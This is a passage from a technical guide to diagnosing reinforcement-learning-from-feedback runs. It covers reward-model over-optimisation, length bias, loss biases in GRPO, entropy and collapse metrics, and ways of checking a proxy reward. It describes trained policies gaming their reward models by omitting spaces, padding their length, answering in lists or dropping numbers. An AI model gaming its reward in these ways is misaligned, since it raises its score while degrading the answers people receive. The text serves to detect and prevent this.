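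If the two variances are equal, only half of any gain in proxy reward reflects better quality, but quality still rises whenever proxy reward does.

Answer quality can fall while reward rises only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy starts to produce text unlike the text the reward model was trained on. A feature that accompanied good answers in the training comparisons, such as length, keeps earning reward after it stops improving answers.

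Reward model errors can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount. It still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n sampling with it does not systematically reduce quality. The same paper cites a 2025 analysis in which quality could rise and then fall, but could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and recover. The hump-shaped curve is common, but an imperfect reward model does not guarantee one, and a team cannot count on an initial period of safe improvement.

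### Two runs with high rewards and no spaces

Gao and colleagues used a simulated human, but a similar failure occurred in the two 1-billion-parameter runs of Huang and colleagues that reached a KL of about 50 and 85 nats, where the reward model was trained on real human comparisons. Both runs ended with a higher penalised reward than the others of that size, so they were the best by PPO's own objective, yet GPT-3.5 rarely preferred their summaries to the human-written ones. One summary starts with "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and continues without spaces to the end, though its brackets and full stops are in the right places.

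That summary's content is plausible, which may be why it scored well. The reward model was probably trained on comparisons that contained hardly any text without spaces, so it would not have learned to score such text lower. The reference model would rarely generate such text either, which may account for much of the KL.

These runs may not have followed the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues describe. On a set of paired summaries, the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% for the 2.8-billion-parameter models and 77% for the largest. At 40%, GPT-3.5 prefers the lower-scoring summary more often than not, so the win rate it gives the policy could have fallen from the first step. Win rates at intermediate checkpoints would show whether it did. The same small reward models agreed with human raters 63% of the time, so GPT-3.5's judgments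 don't always match people's, though few people would like the missing spaces either.

### How far the training data can take a policy

The 2022 experiments did not address how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback supports. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data helped after that. Repeating the same data four times made no difference to the gold reward. They found no simple law for the effect of data size.

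Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. The best achievable gain grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL that the policy may reach.

The idea behind the law is a selection problem. Suppose each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. The best of m responses then lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average when m is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the data can at most identify the best of those. A KL budget sets a second limit, because a policy that knows nothing but may move K nats can gain no more than σ√(2K) even with a perfect ranking to follow. The smaller of the two limits applies:

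$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The factor p is the probability that a response is relevant to the prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that the bound also holds with noisy comparisons, and they construct a case that comes within a constant factor of it.

Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the achievable gain by only 41%.

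Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied both best-of-n and exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses according to the formula for the optimal policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward along the curve.

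With the smallest proxy and best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, which rules out growth in proportion to √M or M. But log M explained 99.0%, and a significance test could not distinguish it from √log M at this proxy size. With noise-free labels, the test favoured √log M for the two larger proxies. With a third of the labels flipped at random, and closer gold scores making a flip more likely, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The data firmly support slow, logarithmic growth, but the case for the square root depends more on the theory.

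The law implies that the KL budget should grow like log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons should raise the budget by only about 2.3 nats. The policy misses some of the available gain if the budget is smaller than this, and mostly exploits the proxy's errors if it is larger.

The law does not give an exact stopping point. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper bound stops growing at 13.3 nats, while the gain the construction guarantees stops growing at 6.7 nats. The fits also concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The law is flat beyond the limit, whereas real gold rewards can fall, so it does not estimate how much further training would lower them.

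Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies or collect human preferences. PPO normally uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so stopping a PPO run at 7 or 13 nats based on these results would be a mistake. A team that has already found a good stopping point for its setup can more safely use the law to judge how little that point should move when it collects more data.

### Other recent measurements

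In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a conventional reward model. With a loose KL constraint, their models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning law fitted their results when they used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. But a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the law is convenient but not established.

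*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a decline in the gold score during training with rubric rewards, for which a judge checks each response against a list of criteria. On hard medical questions outside the training set, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell further, dropping 22 points from its peak.

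The drop can come very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO experiment on legal questions with checkable answers, in which accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. That sample is small, but a larger test after training leaves little doubt that accuracy fell, since 141 of 320 questions went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Accuracy dropped even though the KL was low, at about 0.007 at step 45. If that is a mean per token, it would amount to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer.

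Collecting new comparisons during training should help, because the reward model then learns from the kind of text the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues extended their law to k rounds of collection, each covering an equal part of the distance d. It predicts an additional gold reward of b·d·log k, so three rounds add 1.10·b·d and six add 1.79·b·d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulation with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

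### Held-out prompts

Held-out reward is the easiest check to run, but it usually won't reveal over-optimisation, because it comes from the same reward model. A policy that has learned to raise its reward by leaving out spaces will also leave them out on held-out prompts, and the held-out reward will rise too.

In the medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout*, for example, the proxy score of 72% apparently comes from held-out questions, since the reward on the training prompts was about 98%. The drop from 98% to 72% shows that part of the training reward did not carry over to new questions. But the held-out proxy score was still rising hundreds of steps after the gold score began to fall.

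### A second reward model

A second reward model can reveal errors in the one used for training, as long as it doesn't share them. Lambert describes an early version of this test, in which Anthropic researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against the first model and used the second only to score the policy's outputs. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second.

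Eisenstein and colleagues examined how different the second model has to be. They pre-trained five T5 language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The 25 resulting reward models were nearly equal on validation data. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one reward model selected the best of n responses, models with the same pre-training rated its choices lower than it did, and models with different pre-training rated them much lower. The models' rankings of the policy's responses also diverged during RLHF, especially under a weak KL penalty.

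A second reward model built on the same base model as the first will understate over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this happened in the Anthropic test. Sharing the preference data has a similar effect. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen them. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more over-optimisation, with win rates that fell as the KL grew.

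If the second model's score falls while the first one's rises, the policy is very probably exploiting the first model. A rise in both scores is less conclusive, because quality may have improved or the policy may have found an error that both models share.

### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the mean or the lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree, prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n. With PPO, these methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

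Eisenstein and colleagues are less optimistic about ensembles. In best-of-n on summaries, responses chosen by ensembles whose members had different pre-training won 90% of comparisons against the supervised model's responses, while those chosen by single reward models won 85.3%. In RLHF, where the KL rises much higher, even these ensembles sometimes failed. An assistant trained on helpfulness data started to answer in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data had this format, but after RLHF about half of the policy's did, both with the full ensemble and with each of three of its five members on its own. Another policy, trained for factual accuracy, learned to leave numbers out of its summaries. No member of the ensemble penalized either pattern, so averaging their scores could not correct it.

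The correlation between errors determines how much an ensemble can help. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the variance of the average error of J judges:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If judges' errors have an average correlation of 0.5, averaging the scores of five judges reduces the error variance by 40% compared with a single judge, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 50%. In one audit, panels of four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

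An alarm based on disagreement within an ensemble misses the errors that all members share. If every judge overrates lists by one point, their scores are the same as if lists really were one point better and every judge were right. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that no analysis of scores from inside the ensemble can identify a shared error. High disagreement can also be a false alarm, because errors specific to single judges largely cancel in the mean.

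An outside measure of quality is therefore necessary, but models do not easily provide one for open-ended writing. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, both held out of their ensembles. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a response that one judge ranked highly tended to do worse with the other. The choice of judge as the gold reward could therefore produce or hide a hump in the curve.

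Human comparisons of saved checkpoints avoid this problem at a moderate cost. With 400 comparisons per checkpoint, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points. The peak in the laws of Gao and colleagues is broad, so a handful of checkpoints spaced evenly in √KL should be enough to find it.

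## What the output-length curve reveals

Response length can be measured by counting tokens, whereas checking whether a higher reward means better answers takes a second reward model or a human judge. In RLHF, length often rises together with reward. The reward model may give long answers higher scores, the loss may penalise long bad answers too weakly, the policy may be failing to stop before the token limit, or the answers may contain more useful material. The length curve looks the same in all four cases. The KL summed over each response may also rise just because the responses have more tokens.

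### How reward models come to favour long answers

Singhal and colleagues ran their PPO experiments on three preference datasets to find out why responses grow longer. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people chose the better answer to an open-ended question. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical question forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD has 40,000 synthetic comparisons from conversations. A language model wrote both the good and bad responses under different instructions, for example to be unhelpful.

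The preferences in these datasets favor longer answers only slightly. The longer answer is preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models favored length much more strongly. Across eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several epochs. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, even when people had preferred the shorter one. A small set of easy pairs probably teaches the model to reward length, and it then applies this rule everywhere.

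They also removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation with length stayed at 0.62. On Stack, the correlation disappeared and accuracy was still 62%. The policy trained with this balanced Stack model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 before training, and beat the standard PPO policy in 57% of comparisons.

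PPO does not always lengthen answers. In one test, the scores from a harmlessness reward model had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length, and PPO with this model did not make responses longer. Singhal and colleagues point out that harmless responses, such as refusals, are often short.

### Splitting a reward gain by length

Suppose a reward model gives every short answer 0 and every long answer 1. Before training, 20% of the policy's answers are long, and afterwards 80% are. The mean reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although neither short nor long answers score better than before. If training had also added 0.1 to every answer's score, the mean would have reached 0.9, and only 0.1 of the 0.7-point gain, or 14%, would have come from something other than length.

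Singhal and colleagues applied the same idea to real runs. They sorted the responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after PPO:

$$\text{within-length gain}=\sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

The weight w_b is the fraction of responses that fall in band b when the responses from the models before and after training are pooled. If both models contribute the same number of responses and every band contains some from each, the rest of the gain is exactly the part due to the shift between bands.

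| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Same share with a KL coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04 | 15% | 57% | 19% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers, and only 2% occurred within length bands. The 2% figure is fragile, however, because average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, leaving few bands with responses from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average at 120 tokens. In that run, 15% of the gain was within bands, so length still accounted for most of it.

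The split describes the reward, not the quality of the answers. The within-length share would still be 2% even if the longer answers on WebGPT really were better and the reward model correctly scored them higher.

### Training on length alone

The same study also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest at a target length L, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer gets a reward of 0.64 at 100 tokens, 1 at 156 and 0.53 at 230. For comparison, Singhal and colleagues took eight responses from the supervised model and kept the longest. A simulated judge, built from 12 prompted OpenAI models, then compared every method with the supervised model on 500 held-out prompts.

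| Win rate against the supervised model (average tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO rewarded only for length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO rewarded only for length, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The standard error of a win rate from 500 comparisons is about 2.2 points, so the differences between standard PPO and length-only PPO are within sampling error. By this measure, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did no better than a formula based only on length.

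Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated judge may favour long answers, which could explain part of the result. But the table shows that the judge does more than count tokens. On WebGPT, length-only PPO won more often with 118 tokens than the longest-of-eight method did with 141. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty made the answers much longer and cut the win rate from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. If they are right, rewarding length can improve answers indirectly, and a rising length curve could accompany a real improvement that the reward model did not cause.

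### Learning to stop

A response ends when the policy writes the end-of-text token, so the length curve also depends on how well the policy has learned to use that token. In the summarisation experiment, Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token so that the model would learn to stop. A model that has not learned to stop tends to keep writing, which adds to any growth in length that the reward model causes.

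Under a second rule, Huang and colleagues give a fixed score of −1 to every summary that reaches the 53-token limit without an end token, because the reward model gives no meaningful score without one. In one printed example, the model's outputs start at −4.87 on the first token and reach 0.65 at the end token. The fixed score also encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

The fixed score of −1 discourages unfinished summaries only if finished ones score higher. Two finished summaries from the 1-billion-parameter supervised model scored −3.4 and −4.0 under the largest reward model. A policy starting from such scores would get a higher reward by running past the length limit than by finishing a poor summary. The scale differs between reward models, so it helps to check the scores of finished responses before choosing the fixed score.

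**Reward whitening** affects length less obviously. It is an optional step that rescales the token rewards in each minibatch. If their mean is m and their standard deviation is s, a token reward r becomes

$$\frac{r-m}{s}+m=\frac{r}{s}+m\Big(1-\frac1s\Big)$$

Huang and colleagues found that whitening produced shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often. But at equal lengths, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so the lower overall win rate seems to come from the shorter summaries.

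They do not explain why whitening shortens summaries. One possible reason is that the last term in the formula adds the same amount to every token's reward. Take 30-token summaries that all score 3, and ignore the KL penalties. The mean token reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so every token receives an extra −0.086. Ten more tokens then lower the total reward by 0.86, equivalent to about half a point of the original score. If the average score is −3 instead, each additional token raises the total. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, though logging the mean and standard deviation of the token rewards would make that easy. Singhal and colleagues rescaled only the reward model's scores, using a running mean and standard deviation, and their answers also became shorter than with standard PPO (128 tokens instead of 230 on WebGPT).

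### Running into the token limit

Generation stops at a maximum length, so the length curve cannot rise above it. Suppose the limit is 2,048 tokens, half of the responses end at 500, and the other half would reach 3,000 without it. The logged average is 1,274. If the longer half would reach 6,000 tokens later in training, the average would still be 1,274, and length would appear to have settled.

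In the WebGPT run by Singhal and colleagues, the output limit was 156 tokens during training and 256 during testing. The finished policy averaged 230 tokens in testing, a length the training curve could not have shown. On Stack, the test average of 257 tokens was at the limit, so nearly every response must have reached it. Some of the printed answers break off mid-sentence. Singhal and colleagues note that the Stack answers were already close to the limit before PPO, which left little reward to gain from length and is one likely reason for the high within-length share of the reward gain, 53%.

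In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with verifiable rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to match a street-level panorama to one of five satellite images. The responses grew until many hit the 2,048-token limit, and the reward dropped. Over roughly the next 500 steps, the responses became shorter, the reward recovered, and both curves settled.

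The reward function explains much of this shape. It combined rewards for accuracy and format, a penalty for repetition, and a length term. For correct answers, the length term rose from 0 for a very short response to 0.5 at 2,048 tokens, and for wrong answers it rose from −1 to 0. It therefore rewarded every additional token up to the limit, including some of the early growth, although Xu and colleagues present it as encouragement to be succinct. But a response cut off at the limit usually lacks a final answer, so it earns −1 for accuracy instead of +1. Near the limit, this loss outweighs the length bonus.

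The length bonus cannot explain the output length at which the run settled. On held-out tests, the final model averaged 379 tokens, far below the length with the largest bonus, and chose correctly 82% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the supervised model averaged 1,128 tokens, with a lot of duplicated content, and chose correctly 23% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

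### A length bias in the loss

Length curves drew a lot of attention in 2025 because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without supervised fine-tuning first. Its responses grew longer throughout training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was gaining new abilities, such as checking its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of such growth may come from the GRPO loss.

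GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. Each token's weight is therefore the response's advantage divided by its length:

| Response | Advantage | Weight per token at 100 tokens | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Training reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones, and it penalizes wrong answers less per token as they get longer, so those that hit the token limit get the weakest penalty. As a result, the policy tends to end up giving short correct answers and long wrong ones.

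Liu and colleagues proposed a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the response length. They compared the two methods on school competition mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With both methods, length and reward rose together at first. When the reward gains slowed, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's largely stopped growing. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

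The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each group's advantages by their standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Other experiments support the role of wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compares two versions of a simpler training method with the same bias and finds that training on both correct and wrong responses produces longer outputs than training only on correct ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that harder training questions produce more wrong answers, so the loss increases length until the model can solve most of the questions.

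It is less clear how much the bias matters in ordinary GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers it not very significant, because correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update and their effects on length partly cancel. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments on correct and wrong training samples with Liu and colleagues' correction and found the same performance trends. The bias can therefore change the length curve without changing which training method works better.

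The problem can also affect PPO. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, including those of TRL, OpenRLHF and VeRL. Singhal and colleagues used an earlier version of TRL, so the division may have contributed to the length growth they saw too. It was probably not the main cause, since answers did not get longer in the harmlessness run. Answers also grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a PPO loss.

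The GRPO bias may also last longer with a reward model than with verifiable rewards. With verifiable rewards, few wrong answers remain for the bias to lengthen once the model solves nearly every training problem. But a reward model almost always scores some responses in a group below the average, however good they are, so some responses still get negative advantages, which GRPO spreads over more tokens when the response is longer.

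### When longer answers are better

Some questions need longer answers. One WebGPT prompt asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. Before PPO, the model answered only paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why the other mixtures would not work, though it also repeated itself. Another prompt asks why adults do not roll out of bed. The model's original answer gave one plausible reason in one sentence. Its answer after PPO was several times as long and concluded that adults stay in bed mostly because of choice and comfort.

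In reasoning tasks, extra tokens can hold intermediate steps. The early part of the Dr. GRPO run supports this, because length rose with reward even without the division by response length. That rise is weaker evidence that particular habits help. Liu and colleagues found that self-reflection, such as going back to check a step, was more frequent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in its base model, but responses containing it were not necessarily more accurate.

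The summarisation experiment is the best evidence from RLHF that PPO can improve outputs beyond making them longer. PPO's summaries were generally longer than the supervised model's, so Huang and colleagues grouped summaries by the logarithm of the ratio of their length to that of the human-written summary. GPT-3.5 chose PPO's summaries more often than the supervised model's in every length group. PPO's win rate also increased with length, which could mean that longer summaries covered the posts better or that GPT-3.5 is biased towards long summaries.

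### Plots that separate the explanations

Plotting average reward by response length shows whether the reward gain comes from longer responses. The plot compares an early and a late checkpoint on the same prompts, with their responses grouped into length bands. If overall reward has risen but the average within each band has not, the policy has gained by moving to longer responses. Where the two checkpoints' response lengths barely overlap, as on WebGPT, responses from intermediate checkpoints can fill the gap.

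The **truncation rate** is the share of responses that reach the length limit without an end token. When it is high, the average length understates how long the policy would write, so a flat length curve is weak evidence that length has stabilized. A short test with a higher limit shows how much longer the responses would run. When responses get shorter while the truncation rate falls and the reward rises, as in the run by Xu and colleagues, the policy is learning to finish its answers.

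**Length by score** helps distinguish a reward model that favours long answers from a bias in the loss. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) plots the difference in length between correct and incorrect responses during training. Under GRPO, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's incorrect responses were much longer. With a reward model, one can compare the responses above and below the average score for the same prompt. A reward model that favours length makes the high-scoring responses longer, while the loss bias makes the low-scoring ones longer. The prompt has to be the same because hard questions tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong. The two effects can cancel, so a small difference does not rule out either. A second run that divides the loss by a constant would show whether the loss is responsible.

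A **length-controlled win rate** compares two models only on responses of similar length, as Huang and colleagues did. If the trained model wins overall but not at equal lengths, its advantage comes from length or something correlated with it. That advantage may still be real, since controlling for length also removes the benefit of useful details that take more words. To test this, an editor could cut the long answers to the earlier length without removing any facts, and human raters could compare the two versions. If the raters like the edited versions just as much, the extra words were padding.

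## Telling convergence from collapse

When the reward stops rising, the policy may be close to the best it can do, or it may be stuck in one narrow way of answering. Suppose one policy answers a prompt in dozens of ways that average 2 points, and another writes the same 2-point answer every time. Both reward curves are flat at 2. To tell the policies apart, we need curves that show how widely each policy spreads its probability over responses and how large a gradient each batch still produces.

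### A rising reward without better answers

Zheng and colleagues looked for such curves in 2023 so that they could follow a run without constant human evaluation. Their policy was a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model after SFT, and their reward model was trained on about 30,000 comparisons by hired annotators. Under plain PPO, the loss settled and the reward kept rising, but the win rate against the SFT model did not rise with it. When the reward stopped matching the judgement of people and GPT-4, KL to the reference and response length rose, while perplexity, a measure of the policy's uncertainty about the tokens it writes, fell. They call this "pattern collapse", in which the policy gives long, confident responses built on patterns that the reward model scores too highly.

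The distribution of scores on held-out prompts changed too. It kept the same shape while training was stable and developed a long tail after the collapse. The mean reward doesn't show this change in shape. If 5% of responses gain 4 points and the rest gain nothing, the mean rises by 0.2, just as it would if every response gained 0.2. A histogram of the scores every few hundred steps would show the difference.

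Zheng and colleagues found these signals by comparing good and bad models after the fact, which is weaker evidence than predicting a collapse in advance. Every variant they tried, including the stable ones, showed similar changes in length and perplexity early in training, so these shifts don't by themselves indicate a failing run. They suspect the changes reflect a bias in the reward model. They claim only that the curves can catch serious deviations, and models of similar ability remained hard to rank.

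### Why tight clipping only delays the drift

The same team compared several ways of restraining the policy. The simplest is to standardise each reward and cut off the extremes:

$$\tilde r=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r-\bar r}{s},\,-\delta,\,\delta\Big)$$

Here r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, and δ is the limit. If the scores are normally distributed and δ is 0.3, 76% of them lie outside the limit, so most responses receive exactly +0.3 or −0.3. A response that the reward model greatly overrates then receives no more than one slightly above average. But it still receives more than an average response, so the policy keeps moving toward the overrated pattern, with no penalty that grows as it moves further away.

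The run with δ = 0.3 fits this account. It looked stable for a while, but its curves kept climbing as in the other runs, and Zheng and colleagues infer from the trend that it would have collapsed with longer training. Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher rewards in the second half of training, without a matching gain in human evaluation. Clipping the advantages had a similar effect but was harder to tune. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation without also limiting them changed little.

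A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 kept longer runs stable. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across more tokens, could also do this. But the optimiser can raise its objective just by increasing entropy, so the bonus needs a limit, and changing that limit by 10% made training fail. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend the KL penalty.

Their final recipe combined reward clipping, the KL penalty and a value model trained before PPO began, and training ran stably for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human raters preferred the trained model in 62% of comparisons and the SFT model in 5%. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. But the Chinese model scored lower after PPO on C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam covering 52 subjects, a drop that no training curve would have shown.

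### Entropy and perplexity

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the next token:

$$H=-\sum_{v}\pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and programs average the result over the positions in the sampled responses. A policy that always picks the same token has zero entropy.

Convergence usually lowers entropy, so a fall in entropy alone is not enough to diagnose collapse. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the reference model's entropy over responses is 0.69 nats and the optimal policy's is 0.37. A policy that overshoots and writes A 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06. For a real model, however, nobody knows the optimal policy's entropy.

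Entropy does not have to fall in a healthy run. *JustRL* (2025) reports a 4,000-step run with verifiable rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Late in training, entropy fluctuated between 1.0 and 1.6 with no upward or downward trend. The mean reward rose from −0.6 to 0.4, and responses shortened from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000.

Entropy can also fall when there is nothing to learn. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes runs with random rewards in which entropy fell steadily with PPO's clipping and could rise without it. Part of a drop in entropy may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the reward.

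Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log π over the sampled tokens. When the policy is scored on its own responses, this average estimates its entropy H, so its perplexity is roughly e^H. The entropy and perplexity curves should therefore move together, and counting them as two separate warnings would overstate the evidence.

Perplexity becomes more informative if the reference model also scores the same responses. For a batch of tokens sampled from the policy,

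$$\text{mean }k_1\text{ per token}=\log\frac{\text{perplexity under }\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\text{perplexity under }\pi}$$

Suppose both perplexities start at 5. If the policy's falls to 2 and the reference model's stays at 5, the KL is 0.92 nats per token. The policy has narrowed, but its text is still as likely under the reference model as before. If instead the policy's stays at 5 and the reference model's rises to 12.5, the KL is again 0.92, but the policy is as varied as before and its text is less likely under the reference model. Summaries without spaces would raise the reference model's perplexity in this way.

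Metric names in the log can be misleading. RLinf, another training library, lists the policy's entropy as `train/entropy_loss` in its *Training Metrics* documentation. Some programs log only an approximation of the entropy, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that its own entropy curve shows such an approximation.

### Repetition, clip fraction and gradient norm

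Repetition rate measures how much of a response repeats earlier text, for example as the share of word sequences that have already occurred. A rise is a direct sign of degenerate output, which a person can confirm by reading a few responses. A low rate does not rule out collapse, because a policy can give every user the same well-written template without repeating anything within a response. Detecting this requires comparing responses, both for the same prompt and across prompts.

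Some increase in the clip fraction, the share of tokens whose probability ratio hits PPO's limit, is normal while the policy is learning. If it stays high after the reward has flattened, the updates are still changing token probabilities a lot without improving the reward. RLinf logs this share as `clip_fraction`. It also logs the average of the clipped ratios as `clipped_ratio`, for which 1.0 is a normal value. A `clip_fraction` of 1.0 would mean that every token had hit the limit.

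The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient computed from a batch, and a spike in it often accompanies sudden failure. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained without clipping improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on a mathematics test within 100 steps, with no sign of trouble in the accuracy curve. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. *RAGEN* (2025), a study of models that act over several turns, treats gradient spikes as a mark of irreversible collapse. Many programs scale large gradients down before applying them, and a norm logged after this scaling would not show the spike.

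Gradient norms can help distinguish convergence from collapse when entropy falls. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, policies that earned partial credit for nearly correct answers lost entropy while their gradient norms stayed bounded, which the paper describes as sharpening. Policies that earned credit only for exact answers kept high entropy and had the lowest gradient norms. High entropy and low gradient norms can therefore also mean that a policy is receiving little learning signal.

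### The spread of rewards

If a policy gives the same answer every time it sees a prompt, it gets the same score each time. The standard deviation of rewards can reveal this only if it is computed within prompts, because rewards across a whole batch still vary between easy and hard prompts. Hugging Face describes `reward_std` in TRL's GRPO log as the standard deviation of rewards before they are normalised within each group.

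Rewards that barely differ within a group can still produce large updates in GRPO, because it divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 2.000, 2.001, 1.999 and 2.000, their advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. The policy then learns from differences of a thousandth of a point, which in a reward model are almost certainly noise.

This division also affects the spread of the advantages, which a textbook chapter from Manning uses to check whether any usable learning signal is left. A group's advantages have a spread of 1 if its scores differ and 0 if they are identical. If 30% of the groups have unequal scores, the spread over the batch is √0.3, or about 0.55. The curve therefore shows what share of prompts still produce a signal, but not how strong or reliable that signal is.

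Reward spread can fall or rise during collapse, depending on the kind of collapse. It falls when the policy repeats itself, but the long tail that Zheng and colleagues saw increases it. *RAGEN* reports that reward spread and entropy often became unstable before the reward fell. In one of its PPO runs, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the spread and the mean reward fell together near step 10, so the spread was not an early warning.

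### Criteria for a healthy plateau

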